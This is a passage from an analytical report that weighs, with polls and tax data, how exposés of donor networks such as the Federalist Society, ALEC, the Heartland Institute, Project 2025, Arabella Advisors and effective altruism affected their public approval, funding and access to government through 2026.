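The Supreme Court is the best case for testing whether a long campaign about hidden funders shows up in polls, because pollsters have asked the same question about the Court for years. The figures up to 2025 come from Marquette Law School Poll's *New Marquette Law School national survey finds 55% say Department of Justice* (2025), and the latest come from Marquette Law School Poll (2026).

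| Poll | Approve of the Court | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 66% | Senate Democrats had published *Captured Courts* in May |
| July 2021 | 60% | Amy Coney Barrett had completed her first term |
| September 2021 | 49% | The Court let Texas ban most abortions |
| March 2022 | 54% | |
| July 2022 | 38% | The Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, ending the national right to abortion |
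| September 2022 | 40% | Reporters revealed Barre Seid's $1.6 billion gift |
| March 2023 | 44% | |
| May 2023 | 41% | ProPublica reported Harlan Crow's gifts to Justice Clarence Thomas |
| July 2023 | 45% | ProPublica reported Justice Samuel Alito's fishing trip |
| March 2025 | 54% | Trump had returned to office |
| July 2026 | 47% | The Court had ruled against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship |

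Approval of the Supreme Court fell by 28 points between September 2020 and July 2022. It fell by 11 points and later by 16 around the abortion rulings, a total of 27, with a partial recovery between the two falls. Part of the second fall came in May 2022, after a draft of the ruling leaked. The Marquette Law School Poll also links the July low to that ruling. Approval rose by two points after the news about Seid, fell by three after the reports about Crow and rose by four after those about Alito, all changes small enough to be chance.

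The accusation that the Court had been captured therefore probably caused little of the fall in approval directly. It may have had a slower effect by persuading people who disliked the abortion ruling that donors had planned it, but approval figures can't be used to separate that effect from anger at the ruling itself. Approval recovered to 54% even though the justices' ties to the Federalist Society had not changed, which suggests that any lasting effect was not large.

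People who think the justices decide mainly on politics approve of the Court much less than others do. In November 2025, the gap was about 30 points within each party. Senator Whitehouse's speeches encourage this belief, but disapproval could also cause it, since people who hate a ruling may conclude that politics explains it. Between May and July 2026, the share who held this belief rose from 52% to 58%, yet approval rose by a point.

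The Court's rulings don't fully explain its low approval either. In a July 2026 poll, majorities favoured 11 of the 13 recent decisions covered, but only 47% of people approved of the Court. Loyalty to Trump is part of the reason. Among Republicans, 82% of those who approved of him also approved of the Court, compared with 43% of those who did not. Some of the remaining distrust may come from the accusation that the Court has been captured, and some surely comes from the 2022 abortion ruling.

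Many Americans who disapprove of the Court still accept its authority. The share who said that a president must obey its rulings was 82% in September 2020 and 84% in November 2025, even though approval of the Court had fallen by 22 points.

### Effective altruism and the 63%

The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 looks like another test. Forlini reported that, after it began, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and that hostility to AI seemed to have grown. If officials wanted to calm the public, they had not succeeded.

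The attacks may still have had an effect. Altman and Amodei were warning loudly in the same weeks, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic. If these events raised the share of worried Americans by ten points and the attacks lowered it by four, a poll would show a rise of six points, and the attacks would look useless or even counterproductive. To measure their effect, a pollster would have to show the attacks to a random half of the sample before asking the question.

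The poll asked about AI, not the movement the officials were attacking. Someone could decide that effective altruists are sinister and still fear AI, especially if an AI company's own chief executive had prompted the fear. Opposite shifts in opinion can also cancel out in a national figure, for example if Republicans became calmer and Democrats more worried. If the aim was to prevent legislation, as Forlini suggests, the officials needed to influence Republicans in Congress more than the public.

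### Recruits

People who might join a network have their own reasons to trust it. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and their average age was 32. Criticism from Trump's defence secretary is unlikely to put off many people like that, and may even make the movement more appealing. The FTX collapse threatened recruitment more because it gave people who shared the movement's values a reason to doubt its leaders' judgement.

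Members may also forgive ties that would bother an outsider. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, learning that the trading study's author had received $1 million in consulting fees reduced trust by 36% among economists who study competition between firms, but by only 15% among financial economists. The competition specialists were the more lenient group when the paper was about antitrust and its author had been an expert witness in a similar case. Barrios and colleagues concluded that expertise could not explain this, and that economists were readier to see bias in others than in close colleagues. An AI safety researcher whose friends all have grants from Coefficient Giving might easily make the same allowance for them.

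An exposé can even attract ambitious recruits. A conservative law student who reads that the Federalist Society controls the path to the federal bench has a career reason to join its student chapter.

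## How accused networks responded and what influence they lost

Since 2012, accused networks have tried to limit the damage from exposés by denying the charges, suing, promising to publish more, changing their names, disowning the label critics gave them and explaining themselves to reporters. None of this has made critics stop. Whether a network lost influence depended much more on what its donors and allies in government did than on its own response.

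### Denials, lawsuits and promises of openness

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which has had Koch funding, brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills that legislators can introduce in their own states. In February 2012 a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida shot dead Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old. A national scandal followed over both ALEC and Florida's "stand your ground" law, which lets people who feel threatened use force instead of retreating.

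ALEC correctly denied being the source of Florida's law. Florida passed it in 2005, and an ALEC task force turned it into a model bill some months later, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. But two ALEC members had sponsored the Florida law, and other states then took up the model. The denial did not address the more serious charge that ALEC had spread the law around the country.

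Benton Institute's *As critics gain, ALEC gives ground* reports that ALEC came to think keeping its draft bills private had backfired by letting opponents link it unfairly with such laws. Its leaders promised a change. Yet in 2017 ALEC barred an Arizona Republic reporter from the meetings where legislators and lobbyists vote on drafts. ALEC also says it "proactively shares" its tax returns, but the Center for Media and Democracy, a longstanding critic, found that the newest one on ALEC's website was from 2021. The missing returns hid very little, since anyone can read them elsewhere and none names donors.

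ALEC's biggest concession was to close the task force behind its voter ID and "stand your ground" bills, as the Center for Public Integrity's *ALEC scraps task force behind support for voter ID, 'Stand Your Ground'* reported in 2012. In 2025, ALEC created a new task force whose subjects include "election integrity", the phrase Republicans generally use for measures like voter ID.

Suing worked better, at least for secrecy. A Koch-backed charity took California to the Supreme Court and kept its donors' names from the state, but the case gave people no new reason to trust the charity.

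### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked mainly for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. The organisation now wanted to attract other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The document does not name them, but George Soros's Open Society Foundations and OpenAI are obvious candidates.

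The third reason, that staff felt "open" no longer fitted, is more awkward for a funder accused of hidden influence. The organisation had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and written candidly about the possible drawbacks of new hires, but "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well".

The dates don't support the suspicion that the funder changed its name to hide from David Sacks, who attacked it that same month. Its leaders were already debating a new name in February and showed staff the final choice in October. They may have wanted to leave older embarrassments behind, such as the FTX collapse, but the announcement doesn't mention any. The stated reason about donors is believable, since its chief executive reports in a companion essay (Coefficient Giving, 2025) more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice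 that in 2025 by the time the name changed.

Coefficient Giving's new website may matter more than its new name. Each programme is now a fund that other donors can join, and its page lists the donors "who agree to be named". Each page also shows its own featured grants, instead of one central database. Nirit Weiss-Blatt built her maps of AI safety funding largely from what funders published online, and similar research may now be harder. Coefficient Giving still publishes much more than the law requires, but the change made it less open.

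Coefficient Giving's new name would have been useless as a disguise. Its entry in InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, gives the old name in the first sentence.

### Disowning the movement, or explaining it

Anthropic's leaders have tried to separate themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it outdated. Her brother Dario has also denied any link. Both may be sincere, but Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, and eNCA calls him a leading proponent of effective altruism.

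The denials had no visible effect on the company's accusers, such as the White House memo's author. Dario could have answered more fully by saying which of the movement's ideas he still held and which ties remained.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, decided to explain itself. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said in November 2026 that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He admitted the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health has for years received much more money.

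Robinson's claim about money is plausible. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, raised $415 million in one recent year. Weiss-Blatt originally estimated $500 million for AI risk over about ten years.

It is too early to know whether members' explanations will win trust. The movement has no official spokesperson, so one member's explanation does not commit anyone else. Interviews may also win less trust than publishing the funders' grant agreements would.

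### Two donor revolts in 2012

Color of Change, a civil rights group, had been pressing ALEC's corporate members over voter ID laws since 2011. After Martin's death, it added "stand your ground" laws to the campaign. Coca-Cola, Kraft, McDonald's, Walmart and the Gates Foundation left ALEC. The companies left rather than defend themselves, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pressured Companies Leave ALEC* (2012).

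ALEC's internal records, obtained by the Guardian, show that its corporate members fell from 280 to 214 and its legislators from 2,200 to 1,810 between 2011 and 2013, according to Daily Kos (2013). ALEC drew up a list of more than 40 lapsed companies to win back, called the "Prodigal Son Project", according to Portside's *ALEC Facing Funding Crisis from Donor Exodus*. It also set up a sister organisation, the Jeffersonian Project, that could lobby more openly, UPI (2013) reported. Fischer, writing for one of the groups behind the campaign against ALEC, later counted more than 90 firms that had left.

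The Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, angered its own supporters that May with a billboard. It showed a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with homemade bombs, and the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within a day, but its president, Joseph Bast, refused to apologise. State Farm, several other insurers and the drinks company Diageo withdrew their support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012). Two speakers pulled out of Heartland's conference, including the economist Ross McKitrick, who told the institute that it could not promote debate while comparing the other side to mass murderers.

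Insurance companies and trade groups had given the Heartland Institute more than $1 million in two years, mostly for work on federal insurance that had little to do with denying climate change. SEJ's *Heartland Faces a Mutiny Amid Furor Over Billboard Campaign* reported that the Washington staff who did that work left too. The departing companies had supplied more than 15% of Heartland's budget, according to a Guardian article quoted in DeSmog's *Corporate Exodus From Heartland Institute Continues As USAA and Insurers Bail* (2012).

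Heartland's donors had been exposed three months before the billboard, when fundraising documents that the scientist Peter Gleick had obtained under false pretences became public. General Motors left in March for reasons unconnected with the billboard, but State Farm stayed after the exposure and left only when the billboard went up.

### Money and access afterwards

Both groups' revenues appear in tax data published in ProPublica's *American Legislative Exchange Council* and ProPublica's *Heartland Institute*.

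| Year | ALEC | Heartland |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $7.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2012 | $8.4 million | $5.3 million |
| 2013 | $7.3 million | $4.8 million |
| 2014 | $7.8 million | $6.7 million |
| 2018 | $9.4 million | $5.8 million |
| 2023 | $11.3 million | $4.1 million |
| 2024 | $10.9 million | $3.4 million |

ALEC's revenue fell by $1.1 million in 2013, and it ended the year with a deficit of $1.2 million. The fall in revenue was about what would be expected from losing 66 companies. Most corporate members paid $12,000 to $25,000 a year a few years later, which comes to between $0.8 million and $1.7 million for 66 members. ALEC made up the loss within two years. *ALEC’s Latest Tax Filing Shows Record Revenues* (Moore, 2025) reported that ALEC's revenue reached a record high in 2023. But prices had risen by about a third since the boycott began in 2012, so the record was worth roughly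 the same as ALEC's 2012 revenue.

ALEC's bills kept passing. Reporters at USA Today and the Arizona Republic, working with the Center for Public Integrity, compared the texts of bills from 2010 to 2018. They found that legislators had introduced nearly 2,900 bills based on ALEC models, and more than 600 became law. The published totals aren't broken down by year, so they don't show whether fewer passed after 2012.

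More recent evidence comes mostly from ALEC itself. ALEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an Oklahoma income tax cut as following ALEC's policies, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanking ALEC for helping to extend Trump's 2017 tax cuts. ALEC says that at its 2026 annual meeting it approved 74 model policies and gave an award to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Republicans in Oklahoma and Washington would probably have cut taxes anyway, but senior officials are willing to be publicly associated with ALEC, even though Coca-Cola once found the association too embarrassing.

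Heartland's revenue rose in the year of the billboard but fell far short of its $7.7 million target. Goldenberg reports in *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* that Bast admitted to a financial crisis at the end of that year's conference and blamed both the advertisement and his own poor money management. The tax data support his admission, since Heartland lost $631,000 in 2011 and ended that year owing more than it owned, months before the billboard appeared.

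Heartland's revenue fell by about half between 2011 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Most of the decline came after 2018, so the one-day billboard was probably not the main cause.

Yet Heartland's access to government has never been better. In April 2026 Lee Zeldin became the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency to address Heartland's annual conference (Colman and Chemnick, 2026, *Zeldin stars at climate denial conference*). Zeldin had recently repealed the endangerment finding, the legal basis for federal rules on greenhouse gases, and told the audience to "celebrate vindication", according to CBS News' *EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin tells climate skeptics to "celebrate vindication"*. E&E News' *At climate contrarian gathering, allies urge Trump to keep Zeldin at EPA* called the speech a clear sign of Heartland's growing influence. The speech is certainly a sign of access,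 but it is harder to say whether Heartland influenced the repeal, because the administration had its own reasons for wanting it.

### Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation led Project 2025, a plan for the next Republican president that combined a 900-page policy book with a database of potential staff. Democrats made it a central theme of the 2024 election. That July, Donald Trump wrote that he knew nothing about it. Its director, Paul Dans, stepped down at the end of the month. Trump's campaign managers, including Susie Wiles, said they would welcome the project's demise.

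After winning the 2024 election, Trump gave several Project 2025 authors important jobs. Russell Vought, who had written the chapter on the president's office, became director of the White House budget office. Brendan Carr, who had written the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman, and Peter Navarro, who had written on trade, became a trade adviser. By October 2025, Trump was calling Vought "he of PROJECT 2025 Fame".

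The appointees may not owe their jobs to the project, since Vought had already run the budget office in Trump's first term and Navarro had been a trade adviser. But the backlash evidently didn't disqualify them, and Dans is the only prominent person who seems to have lost a position over it. Trump disowned the project for about four months, while it could lose him votes.

### Arabella and the Gates Foundation

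Arabella Advisors, the consulting firm that managed a group of liberal funds, had about 425 employees in 2023. House Republicans held hearings about it. The District of Columbia's attorney general investigated allegations that it was breaking nonprofit tax law and concluded in 2024 that they were unfounded, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025).

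Clearing Arabella's name did not save the firm. In June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the Gates Foundation decided to stop making grants through funds that Arabella managed. The New York Times obtained the internal announcement, according to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Cuts Support of Nonprofit Network Benefiting Democrats*. The foundation told its staff that it wanted to use fewer intermediaries, and publicly called the move "a business decision" in a statement quoted in Pearce's *Bill Gates Cuts Off Dem Dark Money Network*. WJBC, an Illinois radio station, presented it as one of several moves to shield the foundation from political pressure. The business and political explanations could both be true, and the foundation had good reason to give only the business one.

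Losing the Gates Foundation's money probably hurt Arabella less than the effect of the foundation's withdrawal on other organisations. The foundation had put $450 million through Arabella in 16 years, or about $28 million a year, while three of the funds moved nearly $1.2 billion in 2024 alone. Some nonprofits began to distance themselves from Arabella to protect their own Gates grants, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Capital Research Center's *Bill Gates to Stop Grantmaking via Arabella Advisors*.

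Arabella announced in November 2025 that it was closing, the same week that Open Philanthropy changed its name. Those three funds paid for a new company, Sunflower Services, to take over its administrative business and about 243 of its staff. Lee Bodner, who runs the largest of the funds, denied that Sunflower was created because of the Gates decision. Scott Walter of the Capital Research Center told the Washington Free Beacon that the old name might be "radioactive" and that the new one sounded friendlier.

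Walter's side had helped put Arabella out of business. The firm was well known, though few voters had ever heard of it. The network lost the Arabella name, but its funds kept their projects and now own the company that does their paperwork.

### Effective altruism from 2022 to 2026

When FTX collapsed, effective altruism lost the Future Fund, which had made more than $160 million in grants. By late 2025, Coefficient Giving was directing more than that each year from donors other than Good Ventures, but for different purposes. Twelve donors had committed $125 million to reducing lead poisoning, and another $120 million was for economic growth and scientific progress, so the new money did not simply replace the grants that AI safety groups had lost.

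The accused networks may soon have plenty of money. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile article, predicted that newly rich AI employees would donate through a few organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which were "about to become very powerful, very quickly".

There is less evidence about recruits. The movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years, according to eNCA. "We're on an up right now," Robinson said, pointing to attendance at a conference in New York in October 2026. His organisation runs the conference, so he could be expected to be optimistic about it. Public alarm about AI may also have attracted people regardless of what they thought of Bankman-Fried.

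The movement's access to government changed more with elections than with scandals. Almost a year after FTX went bankrupt, RAND was helping to inform President Biden's executive order on AI with money from Open Philanthropy, so the movement's grantees still had access to the White House. Trump's election reduced that access much more than the scandal had, though Horizon's fellows kept working in Republican congressional offices.

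### Who loses, and why

The fastest losses came from donors protecting a brand. A company that sells soft drinks or car insurance gains little from funding a think tank and can lose customers over it. Donors who give out of conviction mostly stay. The Kochs did not disown Heartland when State Farm did, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) noted, and Barre Seid had already given his company to Leo's trust when reporters revealed the gift. But UPS, AT&T and the brewer Anheuser-Busch were still sponsoring ALEC's conference in 2017, even though all three could lose customers. Most companies seem to withdraw only after a campaign targets them or a group they fund does something as crude as Heartland's billboard.

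Politicians behave differently, because they may need a network's people even when being associated with it embarrasses them. Trump broke with Leo but kept nominating Federalist Society members, much as he disowned Project 2025 but hired its authors. On AI, he had plenty of other advisers, many of them from the industry, and AI safety groups lost their place at the White House. This fits the idea that officials drop the allies they can replace. But all three examples involve the same president, who changes his mind about people more than most.

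The third explanation is that a network suffers most when its accuser holds state power. Arabella is the best case for it. Officials never proved anything against the firm, but the threat of investigation seems to have worried donors. A large foundation depends on its tax exemption, and the executive branch can audit it. Senators have weaker tools. The Capital Research Center's *Attacking ALEC* (2013) accused several of them of harassing ALEC's donors, yet ALEC recovered. Leo ignored a Senate subpoena without penalty.

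ALEC's defenders in that article also treated their opponents' fury as evidence of its effectiveness. They were partly right. Critics choose targets that matter, so accused networks will usually look more influential than others, even if the accusations hurt them. But fury is a poor measure of influence. The Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that also writes model bills, got about 950 of them enacted between 2010 and 2018, well ahead of ALEC, and hardly anyone attacks it. ALEC attracted anger because companies voted on its bills behind closed doors, and because of what some of the bills did.

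The choice of starting year can also exaggerate a loss. ALEC's membership peaked in 2011, just after Republicans won control of many state legislatures, so it might have fallen a little even without a boycott.

This comparison also covers only networks that survived long enough for people to keep writing about them, so it understates the danger of backlash. ACORN, a liberal group that organised poor neighbourhoods and registered voters, did not survive. In 2009 conservative activists released hidden-camera videos of its staff appearing to advise a couple posing as a prostitute and her boyfriend. Congress voted to cut off its federal money, private donors left, and the group began to shut down within months. Later inquiries found that the activists had edited the videos misleadingly. ACORN depended on public funds and nervous foundations, and it had already lost donors' trust by concealing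 that its founder's brother had embezzled money.

Insiders have done some of the worst damage to these organisations. Bankman-Fried's fraud hurt effective altruism more than any journalist had, and Heartland harmed itself by renting a billboard. The Heritage Foundation remained strong after the attacks on Project 2025. But in October 2025 its president, Kevin Roberts, defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had given a friendly interview to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. By the end of the year, several Heritage trustees had resigned and more than a dozen staff had left, many of them for a rival group founded by the former vice president Mike Pence.
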